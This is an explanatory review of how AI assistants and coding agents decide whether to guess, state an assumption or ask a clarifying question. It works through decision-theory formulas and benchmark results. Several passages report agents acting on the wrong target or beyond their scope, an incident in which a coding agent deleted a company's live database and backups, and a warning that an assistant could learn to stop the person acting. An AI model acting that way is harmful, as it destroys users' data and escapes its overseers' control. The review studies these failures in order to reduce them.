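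In this last result, the models came closer to overriding the request than to filling in what it left open. The request left the language open but specified speed, and the models' rankings show that they had some information about which languages suited the request. Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python in public code explains such a strong default, because Python only became the most widely used language on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, in 2024. They suspect that the models' developers favoured Python when choosing training data or encouraged it in post-training.

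Such habits appear to matter less in established projects, where existing code constrains an agent's choices, than at the start of a new one. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 sets of changes that coding agents proposed to software projects. Only 1.3 per cent added a new library to the project, and the agents used a more diverse range of libraries than the earlier study had found.

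Newer agents still differ from one another. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, found that Anthropic's agent and OpenAI's had the same most common choice in 7 of 12 categories. In Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol usually recommended WorkOS for logins, while GPT-6 Astra always recommended Clerk. That comparison used only six wordings. Amplifying also found that asking the same question in English and in Chinese led to different choices, which suggests that an agent's default doesn't simply reflect the best tool for the job.

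### The case for trusting a typical completion

People leave out of a request what they expect any competent listener to assume. A user who wants a product description doesn't add that it should have a beginning and an end. Language models pick up many of these assumptions from pretraining on human text, so the typical completion is often what the user meant.

Silence can also be evidence. Suppose 70 per cent of users want the usual thing and 30 per cent want something else. Those who want the usual thing leave it unsaid 90 per cent of the time, but those who want something else leave it unsaid only 20 per cent of the time. Among requests that don't mention the matter, the share of users who want the usual thing is

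(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 = 91%

The default would then be right about nine times in ten, and asking every time would waste most users' time. Every answer has to fill in something, since a prompt that tries to settle everything would contain more requirements than a model can follow. Common choices have further advantages in software, where well-known libraries tend to be reliable, well documented and compatible with other people's code.

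This argument depends on whether people with unusual needs know to mention them. If they failed to mention their needs as often as everyone else, silence would carry no information and the default would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

The evidence suggests that people are poor at knowing what to mention. Of the requirements developers wrote into their prompts, 65 per cent were ones that models almost always met without being told. Only 14 per cent were conditional, the kind that models usually missed. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 203 cases the researchers rephrased a question after reading the answer, and 176 of the final versions contained information missing from the first. Because the first attempt had disappointed in all these cases, they can't show how often leaving something out leads to a bad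 answer, but they do show that the researchers sometimes realised what they should have said only after reading the answer.

### The case against

An assistant that always completes a vague request in the usual way can serve most people well and still fail the same people repeatedly. Suppose 70 per cent of users want one answer, 30 per cent want another, and the request gives no clue to which. An assistant that always gives the more popular answer satisfies 70 per cent of users. One that gives each answer as often as people want it satisfies 58 per cent (0.7² + 0.3²), so training for average satisfaction will tend to produce the first assistant. The other 30 per cent of users then never get what they want unless they spell it out, whereas the second assistant would satisfy them 30 per cent of the time.

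Scale makes this worse because one model can repeat the same choice across a vast number of projects, whereas human programmers have different habits. If a default library has a security flaw, all of those projects share it. Twist and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which code written by models becomes training data for later models, making the popular choices more popular and keeping better new tools from spreading.

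The assistant's default also may not match what people typically do. A company can shape it through training, built-in tools or hidden instructions, and the company's interests may differ from the user's. In a benchmark by Amplifying, OpenAI's agent Dots built apps on OpenAI's own platform by default instead of using outside services. That may be the easiest option for the user, but it's a product decision and is weak evidence of what people with the same request usually want.

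Users often can't see that the model has filled a gap with a default. A careful reader can spot both meanings of an ambiguous word, but nothing in the request marks a missing fact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes how a model can silently assume a value for something it never asked about. In a long conversation, later answers build on that assumption, and the user may notice it only in the final result, if at all.

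Testing can reveal such gaps, but it takes more work than most people do. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer must read to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that a model breaks an unstated requirement:

N = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − p_relevant × p_violated × p_noticed)

The number of answers a developer has to read to catch a broken requirement depends on how likely the requirement is to apply to an input, how likely the model is then to break it, and how likely the developer is to notice. If a visa warning matters for 20 per cent of trips and the model leaves it out half the time, a developer who always notices the omission has to read 29 answers for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. One who notices it half the time has to read 59. Defaults can change whenever the model does, so the developer would have to repeat this after every update.

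## When should an assistant guess, state its assumption or ask?

An assistant should ask when the expected harm from a wrong guess outweighs the inconvenience of the question. Stating an assumption and carrying on is often even better if the user can see the assumption and easily undo its results. Current agents follow only part of this rule. They ask more often when they can't tell which file or server a request refers to, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more damage.

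### The rule for asking

Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, C the loss if it is wrong, and q the cost to the user of answering a question. Guessing has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. If the answer settles the matter, asking costs q and removes that loss, so the assistant should ask when

(1 − p)C > q

Suppose the assistant's guess is right with probability p = 0.8, and asking takes q = 2 units of the user's time and trouble. If a wrong guess loses the user 1 unit, as when a draft message has slightly the wrong tone, the expected loss from guessing is 0.2, so the assistant should guess. If a wrong guess loses 50 units, as when the assistant deletes the wrong folder, the expected loss is 10, so it should ask.

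Rearranging the rule shows that an assistant should guess only when its confidence is at least 1 − q/C. With C = 50, it should ask unless it is at least 96 per cent sure. With C = 1, asking is worse than making a mistake, so it should guess however unsure it is. A fixed threshold, such as asking whenever confidence is below 90 per cent, gives the wrong answer for C = 50 when confidence is between 90 and 96 per cent, and for C = 1 when confidence is below 90 per cent.

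The rule is a simple case of the *value of information*, an idea from decision theory that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general form for assistants that can choose among several actions and questions. Let θ be something the user might want, b(θ) the assistant's probability for it, and U(θ, a) the value of action a to a user who wants θ. Acting now is worth

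V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If the answer to a question is y, the assistant's probabilities change from b to b_y. The value of the question is the average improvement over the possible answers:

value of question = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and acts when no question is worth its cost.

Suppose a user asks for a flight to London and there are two. With invented numbers, 30 per cent of such users have a deadline that only the early flight meets:

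| Flight | Value with a deadline (30%) | Value without one (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, more expensive | 10 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Late, cheaper | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |

Without asking, the assistant's best guess is the early flight, which is worth 7.9 on average. Most users would prefer the late flight, but a missed deadline is much worse than a higher fare. Asking about the deadline lets the assistant book a flight worth 10 in either case, so the question is worth 10 − 7.9 = 2.1. The simple rule gives the same value, since the early flight is the wrong choice for 70 per cent of users and loses 3 for each of them, and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

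Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, use a similar pair of flights to distinguish useful questions from merely informative ones. If the same airline operates both flights, asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but couldn't change the booking. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures this directly. The agent gets a brief and some records, a simulated operator holds that day's notes, and a solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

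Dong and colleagues apply their formula by having a language model estimate the probabilities and predict the user's answers. They tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. It looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer becomes useful only after a second question.

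### When p describes the typical user

The rule works only if p is the probability for this user. An assistant that learned from other people's requests is more likely to have the average. Suppose the usual answer suits 80 per cent of users overall, but that figure combines two groups. Three-quarters of users want the usual answer 95 per cent of the time, and the rest, perhaps people with an unusual job or disability, want it 35 per cent of the time. Let a wrong guess cost 8 and a question cost 2:

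| Who p describes | p | Expected loss from guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average user | 0.80 | 1.6 | Guess |
| The larger group | 0.95 | 0.4 | Guess |
| The smaller group | 0.35 | 5.2 | Ask |

An assistant that decides by average loss will guess for everybody, because guessing has an average loss of 1.6 and asking has a loss of 2. But guessing gives members of the smaller group a loss of 5.2 each time. If the assistant could tell the groups apart and asked only the smaller one, the average loss would fall to 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.8. Past conversations or a user's files can help it tell them apart, which reduces errors without extra questions for most people.

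An assistant's confidence can also be a poor estimate of p, even for the average user, because a model can make the same wrong guess every time. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) concludes that the key to deciding well when an agent should act is having well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the model is right.

Errors in these estimates can cancel the benefit of the formula. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adapted Dong and colleagues' method and compared it with agents that had a fixed budget of questions. Both kinds of agent asked about equally often, but the value-of-information agent earned 4.5 points less reward. Among the questions it approved, its estimates of their value had a rank correlation of 0.00 with a separate judge's scores. This correlation can understate how well the estimates filter out bad questions, because it leaves out the rejected ones. But the lower reward suggests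 that the agent often chose the wrong thing to ask about.

### Learning the goal from what a person does

An assistant can also learn what somebody wants by watching them. In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016. The 2016 paper called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

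The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal θ and updates it after everything the person does:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(person's action | situation, θ)

Suppose the assistant assigns an 80 per cent probability to the person wanting walls four blocks high and 20 per cent to three, so it builds four. The person then breaks a top block. Someone who wanted three would do this at that moment half the time, and someone who wanted four would do it 1 per cent of the time. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for three blocks and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for four, so the probability that the person wants three rises to 93 per cent. The assistant should now remove the remaining top blocks without waiting for the person to do so.

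The assistant still starts from what people usually build, but it treats this as a guess about the goal and revises it. A policy cloned from recordings has no separate estimate of the goal to revise. The assistant also gains nothing by only appearing helpful, because its reward depends on the person's real goal. Laidlaw and colleagues say that training on human ratings of single answers, by contrast, discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging.

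A test of this idea used a simplified Minecraft in which a person has the plan of a house and the assistant doesn't. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, there are ten block types including air, and more than 10^400 structures are possible. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. If later effects are ignored, the assistant should therefore place a block only when it is more than 50 per cent sure that the block is correct. Digging a foundation requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires a lot.

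PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding it only for its own actions. This helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by preventing the person from acting and doing the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search then tries out sequences of actions against these predictions, as a chess program does, and training teaches the network to choose the actions the search favours. The assistant practises with a simulated partner, which Laidlaw and colleagues built by combining planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions, because imitation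 alone built too slowly and planning alone didn't act enough like a person.

They compared the result with two assistants that learned by imitation. One was pretrained on 10,000 simulated building sessions with the plan hidden, and acted only when it was confident about the builder's next move. The other had extra training on recordings of an expert helping somebody build. Each assistant worked with the simulated partner on 1,000 houses:

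| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the partner | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained by imitation | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Further trained on expert help | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on expert help and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it removed several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

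The comparison leaves open whether imitation can produce a good assistant. The expert helped in only nine of the recorded sessions, so the imitator had few examples to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise as much as it needed. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't include an assistant trained on human ratings, because it is hard to judge a single step such as moving left. They suggest applying the method to chat assistants by having one language model play a user with a hidden task and another judge the result. If the simulated user behaved differently from real users, the assistant could learn to misread real people.

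### Do agents notice that a detail is missing?

Most assistants today must notice what a request leaves out without that kind of training. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long tasks that agents could otherwise complete. The details concerned the goal, the rules to follow, background knowledge or where to find the inputs. They ran agents with and without a tool for asking a simulated user, who could reveal only the removed details.

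On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require several software tools, the results were as follows. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Full request | One detail removed | One removed, can ask | Two removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
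| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

When Opus 4.5 could ask questions, it regained 13.2 points with one detail missing and 41.9 with two missing. Pu and colleagues think asking helped more with two missing because the user had more to add. A larger gap may also be easier to notice, though the two figures come from different tasks.

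The size of the drop depends on how Pu and colleagues built the test. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could all do, which explains the three scores of 100 per cent. They also chose half of the altered requests because agents had consistently failed without the missing detail. They chose another fifth because agents could reliably infer the detail, and Opus 4.5 still solved 90 per cent of those. The overall figures therefore don't estimate how often an everyday omission causes failure.

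Pu and colleagues found that vague wording misled agents more than omission did. One request asked for spreadsheet headings in sky blue and gave the exact colour code. They either deleted the colour or changed it to "a specific shade of blue". Across 13 office tasks altered in this way, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6 per cent of requests after a deletion and 19.2 per cent after vague rewording. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to assume it has found the right one, while an agent is more likely to notice that something is missing when the phrase is deleted. They tested only one model, so others may respond differently.

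Agents that write research reports notice even less. Wen and colleagues sorted the responses of three such agents into those that asked the user something, those that stated an assumption and went on, and those that showed no sign of having noticed. The table gives the shares for the vaguest version of the questions in two of their three test sets:

| Questions | Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
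|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The agents weren't told that a question might be incomplete. Some vague questions are also good questions about a broader topic, so an agent that answers one without comment hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In one case, the original question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A doctor interested in tonsillectomy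 would have found the answer unhelpful, but the shorter question didn't mention tonsils.

In three of the four kinds of altered question, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents mention the more serious gaps, where any assumption is likely to be wrong. Their scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. When the researchers replaced the name of a species with "a fungus", DR Tulu said it would cover two possible meanings and scored 0.25 instead of 0.75, but a user who read that statement would have known at once what to add.

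### Agents respond to doubt but hardly to danger

Under the rule for asking, a question is more worthwhile when the doubt or the possible damage is greater. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied these two factors separately in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They gave coding agents 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether they described the system as contained or as shared, where a mistake would spread. The agents ran without asking for approval, and a program checked what they had changed.

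The table compares the two ends of each scale. The middle column gives the share of runs in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, acted when it used the Haiku 4.5 model. The last column covers all five combinations of agent and model, and gives the share of their actions that hit the right target and went no further than necessary:

| What changed in the instruction | Claude Code acted | Actions that were correct and within scope |
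|---|---|---|
| Target: exact name → several candidates | 65% → 36% | 68% → 9% |
| Action: explicit → very vague | 60% → 42% | 51% → 29% |
| Possible damage: contained → widespread | 50% → 47% | 42% → 43% |

When the target was least clear, three-quarters of the actions affected the wrong object. The agents could usually have asked which branch or server the user meant, and they did ask more often as the target became less certain. But even the most cautious combination acted in 36 per cent of the runs where the target was least clear.

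Vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. Across the four levels, from explicit to very vague, Claude Code asked in 30, 34, 63 and 50 per cent of runs. Ji and colleagues think a missing target gives an agent something definite to ask about, whereas a very vague request may leave it unable to tell what is missing. The vaguer versions also included hints that the system was in live use, so vagueness alone may not explain the rise and fall.

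The possible damage made little difference to how often Claude Code asked, which was in 42 per cent of runs on contained systems and 47 per cent on shared ones. Under the rule, a large increase in C should make asking worthwhile even for a fairly confident agent. The result calls for caution, however, because Ji and colleagues used only two levels of damage and changed only the wording, not the system itself. An agent that inspected the system and relied on what it found would have had some reason to ignore the warning.

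The underlying model strongly affected how often an agent asked. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 2 per cent. The software around the model also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own coding agent but 11 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent offers a more obvious way to ask. A model that asks about a gap in its instructions in one program may therefore fail to tell the user about it in another.

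### Training agents to ask useful questions

A simple way to train an agent to ask would be to reward it for questions that come before a success. But the agent might have succeeded anyway. CLEAT, the method that Huang and colleagues developed, estimates what a question adds:

1. Stop a training task at some point, with the user's hidden goal fixed.
2. Ask about one missing detail, such as the budget, add the simulated user's answer and let the agent finish. Repeat this several times.
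3. Return to the same point and let the agent finish without that question, again several times. It can still ask questions of its own.
4. Subtract the average score in step 3 from the average in step 2.

If the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs with the question and 7 of 10 without it, the value of the question is the difference, 0.1. If the agent ignores or misuses the answer, the value can be zero or negative, even if an ideal agent would have found the answer useful.

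Huang and colleagues use these differences to train a controller and the agent together. The controller, a small network, learns to predict the value of asking about each detail, while the agent learns to take actions that lead to higher scores. As the agent improves, a question can become more valuable because the agent uses the answer better, or less valuable because the agent needs less help, so they keep measuring this value during training. When they stopped updating the controller after an early stage, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

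They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests. The margins varied a lot:

| Test | Untrained model | Best other method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning with unstated preferences | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Telling complete requests from incomplete ones | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Airline customer service | 23.8% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

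The gains in customer service are small compared with the variation between training runs. The agent itself also learned something, since it still scored 59.5 per cent on travel planning when Huang and colleagues removed the controller after training.

Training agents to seek information for its own sake worked less well. Huang and colleagues chose which questions to try in training by measuring how much the answers revealed about the user. Scores fell by 3.3 points in airline service and 2.0 in telecom, compared with training without this guidance. One possible reason is that the agents have a limited number of turns, and asking informative questions left fewer for doing the job.

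All the users in these tests were simulated. CLEAT also requires an environment that can be reset to the same moment so the agent can try again, which is impossible with a real customer. A developer could train in simulation and then deploy the agent, but real users may answer vaguely, change their minds or lose patience.

### The cost of asking too much

Further questions tend to bring smaller benefits. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure, or that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help. Across 300 runs, it asked the executive 124 questions, which raised its average progress on the tasks by 16.7 points. It asked the waiting user 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124. Whether they were worthwhile depends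 on how much the user minds answering them and how much the extra progress matters.

This result also shows that an agent can adjust to q if somebody tells it what q is. Sonnet 4.5 became more selective with the executive, asking least often when it could infer the missing detail. Agents do not have to ask everyone equally often, and a user or employer can state the preference once in the instructions.

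Some agents ask more often than others with little extra benefit. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of its runs and gained 32 points, about the same as Opus 4.5, which asked in 73 per cent. But asking often can help on other tasks. On a set of software repairs with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of runs and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent and gained nothing. It needed less help because it had solved 79 per cent without asking, but it finished behind GPT-5.2.

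Agents also differ in how quickly they get the information they need. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) gave coding agents programming exercises with missing or vague requirements. For each requirement an agent clarified, they counted the turns of conversation it took. GPT5-Coder needed 1.5 turns on average and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4. A clear question about the right detail reduces q, which makes asking worthwhile in more cases.

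Too many questions can also make the answers less useful. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Many of those requests are probably fine, but people who approve almost everything may stop reading. If r is the probability that the user's reply corrects a wrong guess, the rule becomes

r(1 − p)C > q

Suppose the agent's guess is right with probability p = 0.8, a wrong guess does C = 50 units of harm, and a question burdens the user by q = 2 units. Asking then prevents 10 units of expected harm if the user always catches the mistake, but only 1 unit if the user catches one mistake in ten, which is less than the burden of the question. If trivial questions make users answer less carefully, they can weaken the check that matters when the agent is about to delete something.

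The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites earlier research showing that how an interruption affects people's work depends on when it comes. If a user has left an agent running overnight, a question can halt the job until morning. The agent can reduce the disruption by first doing the work that every plausible reading of the instruction requires, as AssistanceZero does when it digs a foundation, and asking only when the readings require different work.

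### Acting reversibly and showing the assumption

Stating an assumption is cheaper than asking because the user has to respond only if the assumption is wrong. It works only if the user notices the error in time. Take the folder example again, with p = 0.8, q = 2 and C = 50. Suppose reading the assumption costs the user 0.2, and correcting an error noticed in time costs 3. If d is the probability that the user notices in time, the expected loss is

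0.2 + (1 − 0.8) × [3d + 50(1 − d)]

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Guess silently, and nobody notices in time | 10 |
| Ask | 2 |
| State the assumption, d = 1 | 0.8 |
| State the assumption, d = 0.9 | 1.7 |
| State the assumption, d = 0.5 | 5.5 |
| State the assumption, d = 0 | 10.2 |

Stating an assumption is better than asking only if the user notices at least 87 per cent of wrong assumptions in time to correct them. Users might notice that many when the assumption is at the top of a short draft, but probably not when it is on page nine of a report. If an agent states its assumption only as it deletes a folder, the user has no time to stop it.

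Making the action reversible can help more than announcing it. If the agent moves the folder to a recycle bin instead of deleting it, the loss from a wrong guess might be only 3, even if the user corrects it late. The expected loss from guessing then falls from 10 to 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking a question. Working on a copy of a document, saving an email as a draft or proposing a code change for review has the same effect. These measures reduce C, so they help even when the agent's estimate of p is wrong.

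An assistant can also wrongly assume that an action is reversible. Ji and colleagues describe a reported incident in 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent working on a task meant for a test system deleted the company's live database and the backups stored on the same volumes. Backups don't make an agent's actions reversible if the agent can delete them too. Ji and colleagues recommend blocking the most dangerous commands, or requiring confirmation for them, at the operating-system level, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent recognising the danger.

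They also found that agents went beyond the necessary scope much more often in some kinds of job than in others. This happened in 14 to 38 per cent of runs, depending on the kind of job, when agents worked on separate objects such as branches or build files. The rate rose to 60 per cent on systems that control live traffic and deployment, and 77 per cent on those that control shared infrastructure and monitoring. A change to a shared setting can affect services the user never mentioned, and a user who sees only "restarted the service" may not realise what else has changed. Asking first is therefore more often worthwhile on these systems than on a separate project branch.

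### What developers want from their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces a new version of the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under this version, models should understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where instructions leave something open, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part called "consider context carefully" covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what somebody wants. In the rule's terms, this is mainly a way to improve p. It could help users who are poorly served by an average, provided that the model treats an old preference as evidence and not as a standing instruction.

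An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more direct about the choice between stating and asking. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among that version's guidelines. This leaves the model with the difficult decision of when to ask. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

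Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to act, says that instructions should be interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. The January 2026 version acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time when Claude is working on a long task without supervision. It suggests finding a way to ask someone while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. It calls for special caution about destructive actions, because the moment before one is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

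That passage covers both C and p, and it is close to the rule for asking. In the DevOps experiment, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 was far from following that rule, and asked only slightly more often when the instruction described a shared system. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 that predates this version of the constitution, so this result doesn't show whether training on such guidance works. A fair test would repeat the experiment with models trained on the newer documents, and vary the system's actual danger as well as its description.
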